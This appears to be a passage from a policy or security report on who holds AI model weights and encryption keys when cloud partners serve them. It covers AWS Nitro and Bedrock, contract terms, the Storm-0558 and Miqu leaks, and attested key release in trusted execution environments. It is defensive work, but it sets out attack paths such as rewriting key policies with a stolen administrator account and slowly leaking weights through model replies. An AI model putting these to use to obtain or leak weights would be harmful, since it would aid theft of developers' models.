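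AWS has since tried to fill part of the gap around the hypervisor. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by an AWS vice president, describes the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component that keeps virtual machines apart. AWS supports it with 330,000 lines of computer-checked mathematical proof. According to Wilson, the proof shows that the engine enforces isolation without logical errors and that no information flows between virtual machines without authorisation. That would protect a developer from other customers on the same host. It does not limit what AWS installs next, and a developer would still have to trust that its host runs the version AWS proved correct.

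AWS has also made the restriction on staff a contractual promise by including the Nitro controls in its Service Terms, which apply to all customers. In the wording that AWS announced, its personnel have no access to "Your Content" on Nitro instances. Weights that a developer loads onto its own instance would presumably count as its content. However, AWS's definition of that term excludes information in access controls, usage policies and permissions. The promise therefore does not seem to cover a key's policy, which determines who can decrypt the weights. AWS staff may well be unable to edit customers' policies, but a developer would need to find that commitment elsewhere. If AWS broke the promise about content, the developer could sue for damages, but that would not recover a stolen model.

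Developers should also check whether the Nitro claims cover the services they use, since the claims concern EC2 hosts, their memory and their disks. Redford and Kuan point out that customers can still choose unencrypted network disks. The claim about disk access does not cover those disks or S3, where many developers would keep their weight files. For its services in general, AWS prohibits staff from accessing customer data remotely and designs its systems to prevent it, but allows exceptions.

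Many developers also use Kubernetes, a system that decides which programs run on which servers. Someone who controlled it could perhaps start a program with permission to decrypt the weights. AWS claims, among other things, that its staff cannot log in to the machines that issue instructions in its managed Kubernetes service, or read customer content on them. Another NCC Group review, commissioned by AWS, found no architectural gaps that would directly compromise AWS's claims about the service.

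Since September 2025, AWS has let customers check part of this themselves. A developer can prepare a server image, the complete software that an instance starts from, and obtain a signed measurement showing that the instance is running that image. This works on instances with AI chips. Before then, a developer could lock its own administrators out of a server, but could not verify that a running server was set up that way. The check is most useful against the developer's own staff and intruders who alter its software. It gives less protection against AWS, because AWS's hardware produces the measurement.

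### Mantle and the models on Amazon Bedrock

When AWS serves another company's model through Bedrock, the model runs in an AWS account that the developer cannot enter. AWS described Mantle, the engine that runs these models, in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025). Mantle has none of the usual tools for logging in to a server remotely, and AWS deploys updates to the inference software only if they have a valid signature. The services that handle model weights and run inference also produce signed measurements of their software, using the same technology that AWS sells to EC2 customers. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, all Bedrock models now run on Mantle.

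AWS explicitly promises that its operators have no technical means of accessing customer data, by which it means material such as prompts and the model's replies. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions for certain models, whose traffic AWS keeps to look for misuse. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. These exceptions concern prompts and replies, and AWS mentions none that would give its staff access to weights.

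AWS makes no equally explicit promise about weights. Amy Herzog, its chief information security officer, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* (2026) that Mantle had launched with "protection for model weights", but gave no details. The design does provide some protection. If nobody can log in to the machines, nobody can copy the weights that way, and the signed measurements should reveal a machine running unapproved software.

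In its public description, AWS does not explain how weights reach Mantle, where it stores them beforehand, who controls their wrapping key, or whether the developer receives the signed measurements. It also does not name who approves an update for signing, though AWS presumably does, since it builds and operates the service. An update that sent the weights elsewhere would pass the signature check if AWS had signed it. The public description gives developers no say in approving updates, though a developer could negotiate one in a private contract.

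Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* tells customers that Anthropic personnel have no access to the inference infrastructure either. This reassures a bank that does not want Anthropic to read its prompts. It also means Anthropic cannot log in to see how AWS handles Claude's weights, so it depends on whatever evidence AWS agrees to provide.

### When the provider loses its own key

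In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. The theft is relevant to model weights because every safeguard that checks who is making a request relies on the provider's own keys. No weights were involved in this case, and there is no sign that the thieves worked for Microsoft.

Microsoft used the stolen key to sign login tokens, which its services accept as proof that a user has signed in. With the key, the intruders could make valid tokens without anyone's password. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel set up to investigate major incidents, reconstructed the events in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after an outage, so the old key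 remained valid. A separate flaw let tokens signed with this consumer key open business and government mailboxes as well. The intruders reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023, using detailed mailbox logs that Microsoft offered at the time only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft later suggested that the key had leaked through a crash report that ended up on its corporate network, but in March 2024 it acknowledged that it had found no crash report containing the key. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key, that the intrusion was preventable, and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

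As far as is known, the intruders used the key only to read email. A forged token for a developer's cloud administrator would be more dangerous, because its holder could change the policy on the weights' key. The holder would look like a legitimate administrator in the provider's log, and if they could also forge a model server's identity, even an external key manager would approve their requests.

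Microsoft reported in 2024 that it had moved its token-signing keys into Managed HSM, a service it also sells to customers, and that it now replaces them automatically. The move should make the keys much harder to copy, though not necessarily harder to misuse, and the automatic replacement should limit how long a stolen key works.

### What can anyone verify?

A developer that rents servers can read its key policies and the record of changes to them, confirm that its disks are encrypted, and check that each server started from the approved image. With an external key manager, it can also compare its own log with the provider's. These checks don't let it inspect the hypervisor or find out who has physical access to the machine. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* states that the company strictly controls entry to its data centres, but a customer has no practical way to test that.

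An auditor with the provider's cooperation could go much further than Redford and Kuan did on Nitro. It could read the hypervisor's source code, try to log in to a live host, and compare the software on a sample of machines with the reviewed versions. It could also examine who approves software for signing and how many of them would have to collude to release a harmful update. A developer could ask for the same audit of the Bedrock services that handle its weights. Even a thorough audit covers only the software in use at the time, and the provider may update it the following week.

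The developer has to trust the provider about those later updates and about the reason codes attached to key requests. Wilson accepts this in general terms, listing "Confidential Computing fundamentally requires trust" among his presentation's themes. AWS's Service Terms allow it to apply upgrades and patches to its services. They commit AWS only to reasonable efforts to give notice of scheduled maintenance, with an exception for emergencies. They give a developer no right to approve a new hypervisor before AWS installs it on the machine that holds the weights.

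## Who holds the weights and keys when a partner serves the model?

A developer that rents servers writes its own key policies, but when a partner serves the model, the partner may write them. Companies usually announce who operates a service, because customers want to know who handles their prompts. They seldom mention weights, and none appears to have said publicly who controls the wrapping key. Outsiders have to infer that from who starts the machines, since a machine that loads an encrypted model must be able to get the data key.

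| Service or site | Who runs the model | Whose computers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Google |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, with exceptions for older customers |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft |
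| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic, possibly rented |
| Apple's largest model | Apple controls the software | Google |
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | Presumably the laboratory | The laboratory |

### Models that the cloud provider runs

AWS has published the clearest description of this arrangement in *Data protection*, part of its Bedrock documentation. According to that page, the Bedrock team owns and operates one "Model Deployment Account" for each model developer in every AWS region where Bedrock is available. (An account is a walled-off set of storage, servers and permissions.) The developer cannot enter these accounts or read Bedrock's logs. After the developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in the accounts.

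In programming, a deep copy is a complete duplicate, not a pointer to the original. AWS mentions only the software, but the software is useless without the weights, so the weights must reach these accounts too. A developer with models in ten Bedrock regions would have ten accounts and probably at least ten stored copies of the weights.

AWS does not say who holds the key to those copies. It could create the wrapping key inside the deployment account, leaving the developer with none of the five powers over it. Or the developer could create the key in its own AWS account and let the deployment account use it, much like the developer in the hospital example. The developer would then keep the policy, a log, and the ability to refuse the next request. The first set-up seems more likely, because a deep copy is meant to work without the developer, and AWS would not want one developer's mistake in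 a key policy to interrupt a service that many companies use. A private contract could still provide for the second.

Since April 2026, this question has also applied to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI's models are now available everywhere* reported that Microsoft's Azure had been the only large cloud to sell OpenAI's models, and that AWS announced its own offering one day after that exclusivity ended. OpenAI (2026) said that its coding tool Codex could now use models served directly from Bedrock, with Bedrock processing all customer data. According to Amazon (2026), the GPT-5.6 models became generally available on Bedrock on 9 July, and two specialised cybersecurity models opened to eligible customers on 11 August. GPT-6 Astra, which Amazon calls OpenAI's most capable model to date, followed on 8 September.

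Amazon's assurances about these models concern customers' data. Amazon promises "zero operator access at the chip" for GPT-5.6, and says it designed the cybersecurity offerings so that nobody can see prompts or outputs. Customers can use Astra without sharing data with OpenAI. Some of these measures should also protect the weights, but neither company specifies in its announcement who can decrypt them. The general rule about deployment accounts presumably applies to OpenAI, in which case OpenAI cannot access those accounts.

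Google runs Claude in a similar way. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* states that Google operates the service as part of its Agent Platform, which older documentation calls Vertex AI. Google also bills customers, sets their usage limits and governs how the service handles their data. The models include Anthropic's Fable and Mythos lines up to version 5.2, although only a limited group of customers can use Mythos. Google Cloud's *Use partner models* describes such offerings as managed services with no infrastructure for customers to maintain. Google Cloud calls inference "the hardest layer to control", but it is referring to control over customers' prompts.

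Google does not seem to have published an equivalent of AWS's page on deployment accounts, so it is unclear whether Anthropic can access the environment where Google runs Claude. Google's machines must be able to decrypt the weights, and Google probably controls the decryption key, though the only basis for this inference is its role as operator.

According to Anthropic's documentation, requests to the global version of the service go to any region with spare capacity, and Google sets its own retirement date for each Claude model, which can differ from Anthropic's. Google therefore needs copies ready in several regions, and it needs a working copy of a model for as long as it offers that model, even if Anthropic has stopped serving it.

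Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so a developer that uses one of them as a serving partner is giving its weights to a competitor. A provider caught copying a customer's model would drive away many other customers. The risk of losing them probably restrains a provider more than a key policy it administers itself.

### Models that the developer runs on a partner's computers

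Anthropic also sells Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Azure's platform for AI models, but runs the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two options for customers, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", and Anthropic operates both. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates the inference on Azure and is the data processor, the company that handles customers' data on their behalf. By contrast, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure itself, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (July 2026).

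With the Azure option, Anthropic is therefore in much the same position as any developer that rents servers. It presumably writes the policy for the weights' key, while Microsoft owns the machines that hold the readable weights in memory. Anthropic could keep the key in Azure's KMS, in a Managed HSM or outside Azure. Neither company says which it chose.

Anthropic lists 18 Claude models in Foundry, but only seven are available on Azure: recent Opus and Sonnet models and two versions of Haiku. The other eleven, including every Fable and Mythos model, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't say that it left Fable and Mythos out to keep its most valuable weights off Microsoft's machines, and other facts fit that explanation poorly. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are older and being phased out, are also missing from Azure, and Anthropic lets Google run Fable and Mythos. The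 Azure option offered just two models when it became generally available, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* set the goal of eventually offering the same models and features under both options.

A customer who picks "Hosted on Anthropic" may well be using a model on another cloud provider's hardware, with that provider's staff in the background. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic sub-processors*, an outside analysis of the companies with which Anthropic shares data, lists AWS, Google Cloud and Azure for all of Anthropic's products worldwide.

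AWS and Google Cloud each sell an Anthropic-run version of Claude alongside the one they run themselves. On Google Cloud, the Anthropic-run version uses Google's computers, and Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* calls it "Anthropic managed". The AWS equivalent, Claude Platform on AWS, changed where it ran the models within about four months of its launch, while keeping the same name and operator. When it launched in May 2026, AWS (2026) told customers that Anthropic would process their data outside AWS's security boundary. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* now states that Anthropic runs the service on AWS infrastructure, though it may still use other computers for workspaces created before 18 September 2026.

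Anthropic advertises "customer-managed encryption keys" for Claude Platform on AWS. A company that uses Claude creates a key in AWS KMS and attaches it to a workspace, which contains the company's prompts, outputs and files. The key gives the company some control over this stored content but none over Claude's weights, which also serve every other customer.

Developers can lose business by running the model themselves. Anthropic directs organisations that need AWS as their only data processor, or that need certain US government security approvals, to Bedrock. InfoQ quotes a consultant on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data. This is a single anecdote, but a regulated company has an obvious reason to want fewer companies handling its prompts. The simplest way for a developer to satisfy it is to let the cloud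 provider hold the weights and run the model.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft both runs OpenAI's models and holds legal rights to them. Its intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032, under terms announced in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The announcement treats "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, separately. That category excludes model weights, architecture and inference code, and "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights." This seems to be the only public statement by either company that mentions weights in connection with the licence.

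The weights of unreleased models may be an exception. The announcement's definition of research IP includes models intended only for internal use or research. Microsoft's rights to research IP were to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. On that reading, Microsoft could lose its rights to an unreleased model years before it lost them to a released one. The wording is loose enough for the companies to disagree about this.

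Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same models to others. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. The new announcement does not mention weights, keys or research IP, so outsiders cannot tell whether the October distinctions still apply.

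Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, which takes more than a licence, so it must have copies of the models that its machines can decrypt. It probably also controls the keys to those copies, because its licence would be worth much less if OpenAI could lock it out by editing a key policy, and Microsoft has had a strong reason to negotiate against that.

There is much less evidence about how far Microsoft's access extends. The announcements do not state how soon OpenAI must hand over a new model, whether Microsoft's own researchers may open the weights, or what Microsoft must do with its copies when the licence ends.

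### Apple, Google and the Gemini models

It is unclear whether Google has given Apple any Gemini weights. In a joint statement in January, Google (2026) and Apple said that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The models would run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for private AI requests. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* summarised press reports that Apple would get a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, modified to run on Apple's servers. If those reports are right, Google handed over about 2.4 TB of weights, assuming two bytes per parameter.

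Apple's executives gave a different account in June 2026. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes one of them as saying that Apple trained its models on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors takes this to mean distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers and does not need the other model's weights. 9to5Mac (2026) takes the same remarks to mean that Apple probably started from Gemini models and retrained them, in which case it would have needed a copy of their weights. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says only that Apple worked with Google "to leverage the technologies behind its Gemini family of models", which fits both readings.

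There is better information about where the finished models run. Two run on users' devices and two on Apple's own servers. The fifth and most capable, AFM Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, so Google hosts a model that Apple developed.

Apple says it keeps complete control of the software on those machines, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. It maintains a permanent ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system. Security hardware from at least two independent vendors must confirm any part that could leak user data if someone tampered with it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

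Apple presents these measures as protection for users' data and does not say who holds the key to the stored weights. But machines that Google's staff cannot read should also protect Apple's weights from them. Google may have little interest in the weights, since Apple describes the model as similar in quality to Google's own.

### Weights delivered to Los Alamos

A customer that cannot send its questions to an outside service may want the model on its own premises. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, agreed with OpenAI to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the lab's Venado supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft on the project and that researchers from Los Alamos and two other laboratories would share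 the model.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes the delivery in an account of a reporter's visit to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In a passage reproduced in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrives in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. The laboratory confirmed in August 2025 that o3 was running on Venado, by then on a classified network, but did not describe how the model got there.

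Carrying weights by hand removes the risk of interception on a network, but someone could still steal the briefcase. Encrypting the weights and transporting the key separately would largely solve that problem. Neither account mentions encryption. The presence of guards doesn't show that the disks were unencrypted, because guarding encrypted disks would also be sensible.

Once the weights were installed, OpenAI probably had no technical control over them. Computers on a classified network normally cannot contact a company's key-management service over the internet. The laboratory must therefore have either a key inside its own network or readable files, and in both cases it decides who may use the weights. OpenAI depends on whatever terms the two sides agreed and on the laboratory's security, which is presumably stricter than that of most companies. A private company, Triad National Security,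 manages the laboratory for the US Department of Energy, so an agreement that restricted only government employees might not cover the people who administer the machine.

### How a customer's employee leaked a Mistral model

In January 2024 a link to an unknown language model called Miqu appeared on the forum 4chan. Users suspected that it came from the French developer Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, to start work quickly with a few selected customers.

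Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Even so, early user tests mostly put it level with or ahead of Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had released openly, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight in fewer bits than the original. Miqu's 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits each but only 35 GB at 4 bits each. Quantisation makes a model easier to smuggle out and lets strangers run it on cheaper computers.

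The copy also had a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model or a particular copy of it. Mensch did not explain how Mistral had traced the leak, so it is unclear whether the watermark helped. If Mistral had marked each customer's copy differently, it could have used the file on 4chan to identify the customer. It would still have needed that customer's access records, or a confession, to identify the employee.

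Encrypting the files would have helped if the leaker had stolen a disk or copied files from storage without permission to decrypt them, but there is no sign that this happened. An early-access customer that runs a model on its own machines needs permission to decrypt it, and an employee who can log in to those machines can usually copy the readable weights. Withdrawing the key after the leak would not have helped either, because the file on 4chan was already readable.

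Mistral could have prevented the leak more reliably by running the model itself and selling the customer access to it. It could also have released the key only to machines that the customer's staff could not log in to. For an old model derived from a public one, it may reasonably have decided that neither was worth the trouble. A developer should be more careful with its best model, since this leak came from someone at a company Mistral had chosen to trust.

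### What the contract has to settle

Where a partner can decrypt the weights, the developer relies heavily on the contract. The contracts between the large developers and their serving partners are mostly secret, and the companies do not appear to have published any terms on the custody of weights. The terms below cover gaps in the arrangements above and are not taken from a known agreement.

| Term | What the developer would want in writing |
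|---|---|
| Copies | How many the partner may keep, counting backups and modified versions |
| Locations | Which regions and buildings the partner may use, with notice before it adds one |
| Staff access | Which roles can decrypt the weights or edit the key's policy, and how many people must approve |
| Subcontractors | The same limits for every company that handles the machines, and a right to refuse new ones |
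| Deletion | A deadline for destroying files, data keys and wrapping keys |
| Audit | Regular access to the key's log, and visits by an independent examiner |
| Breach notice | A deadline in hours, starting when the partner suspects that someone has reached the weights or a key |

A contract needs to define "copy" carefully, because one that covered only the files the developer delivered would miss a quantised version like the one that leaked from Mistral's customer. It might also miss fine-tuned versions, which a customer makes by training the model further on its own data. Bedrock copies developers' training software as well as their inference software, presumably to allow this fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model still contains most of the original developer's work, so stealing it is much the same as stealing the original.

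Apple's ledger of Google's hardware suggests that a large cloud provider can account for individual machines if a customer insists, so it may be realistic for a developer to ask where every copy of its weights is. But Apple is an exceptionally powerful customer, and a young AI company that needs Google's computers more than Google needs its business might not get the same treatment.

A partner can promise to delete the weights more easily than a developer can check that it has. If a single wrapping key protects all the partner's stored copies, destroying that key makes them unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. This fails if the partner has kept a data key or a readable copy of the weights, and no inspection can prove that it hasn't. The contract should also set the deletion date. If it lets the partner decide when to retire a model, as Google's control over Claude's retirement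 dates might suggest, the partner could have a legitimate reason to keep the weights long after the developer wants them gone.

The audit clause matters most where the developer cannot enter the partner's systems. On Bedrock, a developer would need AWS to report how many times machines had unwrapped the data key and how many times they had started before it could compare the two figures. An examiner could check that the figures were genuine and look for people who could edit the key's policy but were not on the agreed list.

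A partner can only report a breach it notices. In the Storm-0558 case, a customer, the US State Department, discovered the intrusion into Microsoft's email service. A developer can put a different watermark in each partner's copy of the weights and forbid partners to remove it. If the weights then turn up on a public forum, the developer can tell which partner they came from without waiting for that partner to report a breach.

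## Can a developer keep the key while a partner runs the model?

A developer can keep control of its wrapping key while a partner runs the model if the partner's machines can prove what software they are running before they receive the data key. Engineers call this attested key release. It can stop a partner's administrators, and anyone who breaks into their accounts, from reading the weights with ordinary tools. It is much weaker against a partner willing to tamper with its own hardware.

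The method relies on two hardware features described earlier, the trusted execution environment (TEE) and attestation. A TEE is often a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and blocks the rest of the system, including the host's hypervisor, from accessing it. Debugging tools that could watch a program run do not work inside the TEE. For attestation, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software, called a measurement, as the protected machine starts. Changing even one line of the software changes the measurement. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that only genuine hardware should have.

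Intel offers two TEEs, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's SEV-SNP is also for virtual machines, and recent NVIDIA accelerators have their own TEE.

### From encrypted files to a running model

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process for a developer whose model runs on another company's machines:

1. The developer builds and signs a guest image, the complete software for the virtual machine that will load the model. It encrypts the weights and places the key in a KMS, along with a policy for releasing it.
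2. The partner configures its hardware and starts the virtual machine from the developer's image.
3. A verifier, a program that checks attestation evidence, sends the virtual machine a nonce, which is a random number that it uses only once.
4. Software in the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the accelerator, together with the measurements of the image, and ties all of it to the nonce.
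5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values.
6. The key broker, the part of the KMS that hands out keys, confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result. It then sends the key into the protected virtual machine over a secure connection.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The data key travels over the partner's network in step 6, so it needs protection on the way. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's proposed version, the protected machine creates a temporary public and private key pair and includes the public key in its signed evidence. The KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it with that public key. Only the machine that produced the evidence can decrypt the result, and the wrapping key never leaves the KMS.

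In the earlier hospital example, the developer's policy let machines unwrap the data key because they belonged to the software company. With attested key release, the machines would also have to run the approved software inside a TEE. A company employee who logged in to the host would then see only encrypted memory.

NVIDIA lists six findings that make the verifier refuse. The right-hand column gives an example of what each refusal could prevent.

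| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Stale evidence | The partner records a good machine's answer and replays it from a different machine |
| Unexpected measurement of the guest image | Someone has added a program that copies the weights |
| Unexpected firmware | The machine runs an old version with a known flaw |
| Disabled security features | Someone has started the virtual machine in a debugging mode that lets the host inspect it |
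| Revoked certificates or similar supporting data | The chip maker no longer vouches for the key that signed the evidence |
| Accelerator in an unapproved state | The accelerator's own protection is off, so the weights would be readable there |

These checks restrict what the partner can do with its own machines. If it installs new firmware, the machines no longer match the approved values, and any that then restart get no key until someone updates the policy. The partner can still switch the machines off or block their network connection. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* therefore treats the operator of the machines as trusted to keep the service available, but not with readable weights, keys or memory.

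The same design keeps the developer away from the customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs. This could appeal to regulated customers who now prefer a service run by their cloud provider because it excludes the developer. A bank could keep its prompts from the developer without the developer having to reveal its weights to the company that runs the machines.

### Where should the KMS be?

Under attested key release, anyone who can edit the release policy can still obtain the weights. In NVIDIA's process, the developer uploads its key to an "on-prem KMS" run by a "key-release authority" that by default does not administer the host. If that authority were the partner's own IT department, the partner could approve any software it liked. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against a compromised key-release administrator, so the developer needs to know who fills that role.

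Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS.

| Location of the KMS | What an intruder can do with the developer's cloud administrator account | What the cloud provider can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's account at the cloud that runs the model | Edit the policy and decrypt the weights | Bypass the policy | Little extra work |
| A system the developer runs elsewhere | Copy the encrypted files, but not edit the policy | Refuse to pass on requests | Building a secure KMS and protecting its connection |
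| Inside the TEE that runs the model | Copy the encrypted files; there is no outside policy to edit | Shut down the TEE | Building a KMS that works, and keeps its key, inside the TEE |

Their earlier example of an intruder who takes over the developer's AWS administrator account shows why the location matters. If the developer has added an attestation condition to the key's policy in AWS KMS, the KMS unwraps the data key only for a machine with the approved measurement. The intruder cannot forge the measurement, but he can rewrite the policy to accept his own account without any attestation, so the condition only stops people who cannot change the policy.

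If the developer runs the KMS on its own machine elsewhere, an intruder with the stolen AWS account cannot control the policy. He can copy the encrypted files, and he might be able to start another copy of the approved software and have it pass attestation. That would give him a working model to query, but the weights would still be inside a TEE that he cannot read.

If the key is kept in the developer's own key management service (KMS), an intruder has to break into two systems. A developer that uses the same employee logins for both would lose most of this protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they write that this location "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor". The developer's KMS also has administrators, and someone who takes over one of their accounts can edit its policy.

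Attested key release also makes a separate KMS harder to build, because the developer must write or adopt software that checks attestation evidence correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the KMS validates a signature incorrectly, an attacker could replace the approved software with a malicious version and still receive the key. A developer with little experience with this might make its weights less safe by leaving the cloud provider's KMS.

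Placing the KMS inside the TEE removes both the outside connection and the outside policy. The TEE generates the key, and the key never leaves it. The research organisation RAND has proposed five security levels for model weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the two highest effectively require this arrangement. But some current TEEs have no permanent storage or no reliable way to generate secret random numbers. A KMS could keep its key in the TEE's encrypted memory instead, but then the TEE would have to stay on. If it stopped, the key would be lost, and the developer would have to encrypt the weights again from another copy.

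This would be harder in a large service. If 1,000 servers each generated their own key for a 2 TB model, the partner would have to store a separately encrypted copy for each server, or 2,000 TB in total. To avoid this, the servers would need to check one another's attestation and share a key. Neither the partner nor the developer would hold the key, so the developer could refuse a later use only if it had built a way to do so into the software.

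The best location for the key therefore depends on who the partner is. If the partner is a software company that rents its machines from a cloud provider, the developer can keep the key from that company by using a KMS in the developer's own account at the provider, though the provider could still bypass the policy. If the partner is the cloud provider itself, as with Bedrock, the partner holds any key stored in its KMS, so the developer would have to run the KMS elsewhere or put it inside the TEE.

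### Who builds the software that loads the model?

Attestation can prove that a machine is running the agreed software, but that software may still leak the weights. It has to decrypt the weights, and usually the customers' prompts, to run the model. If the partner builds the software, it could add a function that sends the weights elsewhere, and if the developer builds it, the developer could add one that sends itself the prompts. The machine would pass attestation in both cases, because the harmful function would be part of the approved measurement.

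NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also describes a third worry, this one for the partner. A company that hosts somebody else's software cannot be sure that the software won't try to break into the host. If the software runs in a TEE, the host also can't monitor it in the usual ways.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that all parties must be able to read the source code of the software that runs the model. The developer and the partner could own the code jointly, or they could publish it so that customers can inspect it too. Publishing it need not reveal anything about the model, because the software should contain no secrets. It only has to fetch encrypted weights, obtain the key and run whatever model it loads. One well-designed program could serve many models and would seldom have to change.

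A finished program might contain something that its source code does not, so reading the source is not enough. A reproducible build solves this by having each party compile the same source with the same tools and check that the results match exactly. If the developer and the partner get the same measurement, neither has added anything that is missing from the source. Compiling the program, building the container (a package that holds the program and the files it needs) and preparing the final image must all be reproducible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Bazel as a build tool that can do this for Google's Confidential Space, a service for running containers in a TEE.

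When exact reproduction is impossible, they suggest analysing the finished program and comparing it with the source, or using a program that a third party has built and vouched for. Both are weaker than exact reproduction, because an analyst can overlook a few altered instructions in a large program, and relying on a third party adds another company to trust.

If a popular code library contains a hidden flaw, the developer and the partner will both build it into their copies and get the same measurement, so a match doesn't prove the program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. They also cite a 2016 conference talk about tools for building SGX programs. Developers downloaded these tools over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced them with altered ones.

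NVIDIA asks for less, saying that the parties do not usually need to review all of each other's source code if they agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and the key-release policy. It reserves source review and reproducible builds for deployments that need high assurance. This lighter review suits a developer that builds the guest image itself, as in NVIDIA's process, because the partner and its customers then bear most of the risk. NVIDIA says the design does not protect them from a malicious image supplied by the developer.

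A developer that accepted a partner's image on these terms would take a bigger risk. Restricting network connections would slow a theft without preventing it, because the service has to send answers out. An image that hid one megabyte of weights in its replies every second would take about 23 days to leak a 2 TB model.

Each update gives the software a new measurement, which someone has to approve. A safe rule would be for both companies to build the update, compare results and sign the new policy before any machine can use it, but this is slow when a flaw needs fixing urgently. The developer must also decide when to remove the old measurement from the policy. Keeping it lets an attacker start the flawed software and ask for the key, but removing it at once means that servers that have not yet received the update cannot restart.

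Flaws of this kind are a serious risk to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in how the software reads its input could let an attacker run code inside the TEE, and NVIDIA excludes vulnerable inference software from the threats its design covers. A partner is well placed to find such mistakes because it can send the model any input and study a published program without time pressure.

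Attestation at start-up would not reveal such a break-in. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine can pass its check and load unauthorised code an hour later. The draft, by the research organisation MITRE and two companies, proposes repeated checks of the hardware and firmware, the software image, and the behaviour of the running system. Because the evidence can amount to gigabytes and may itself be sensitive, a component inside or next to the TEE would check it and send out only a signed verdict of pass, alert or fail.

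A developer could have its KMS refuse any machine with a failing verdict. That would prevent further key requests, but an intruder already inside the TEE could use the data key the machine received at start-up. The draft would therefore do more to shorten the time an intruder goes unnoticed than to protect the weights in the first minutes.

### Extending the protection to the accelerators

A large model's weights are in the accelerators' memory most of the time, so a TEE on the main processor is not enough to protect them. In the cleanest design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the accelerator obtains the data key itself. The main processor forwards encrypted weights that it cannot read, and only the accelerator decrypts them. In another design, a TEE on the processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, and the attestation has to cover both chips.

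A developer can also attach an accelerator that has no such features to a TEE on the processor. The weights then travel unencrypted between the two chips, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach "is not airtight".

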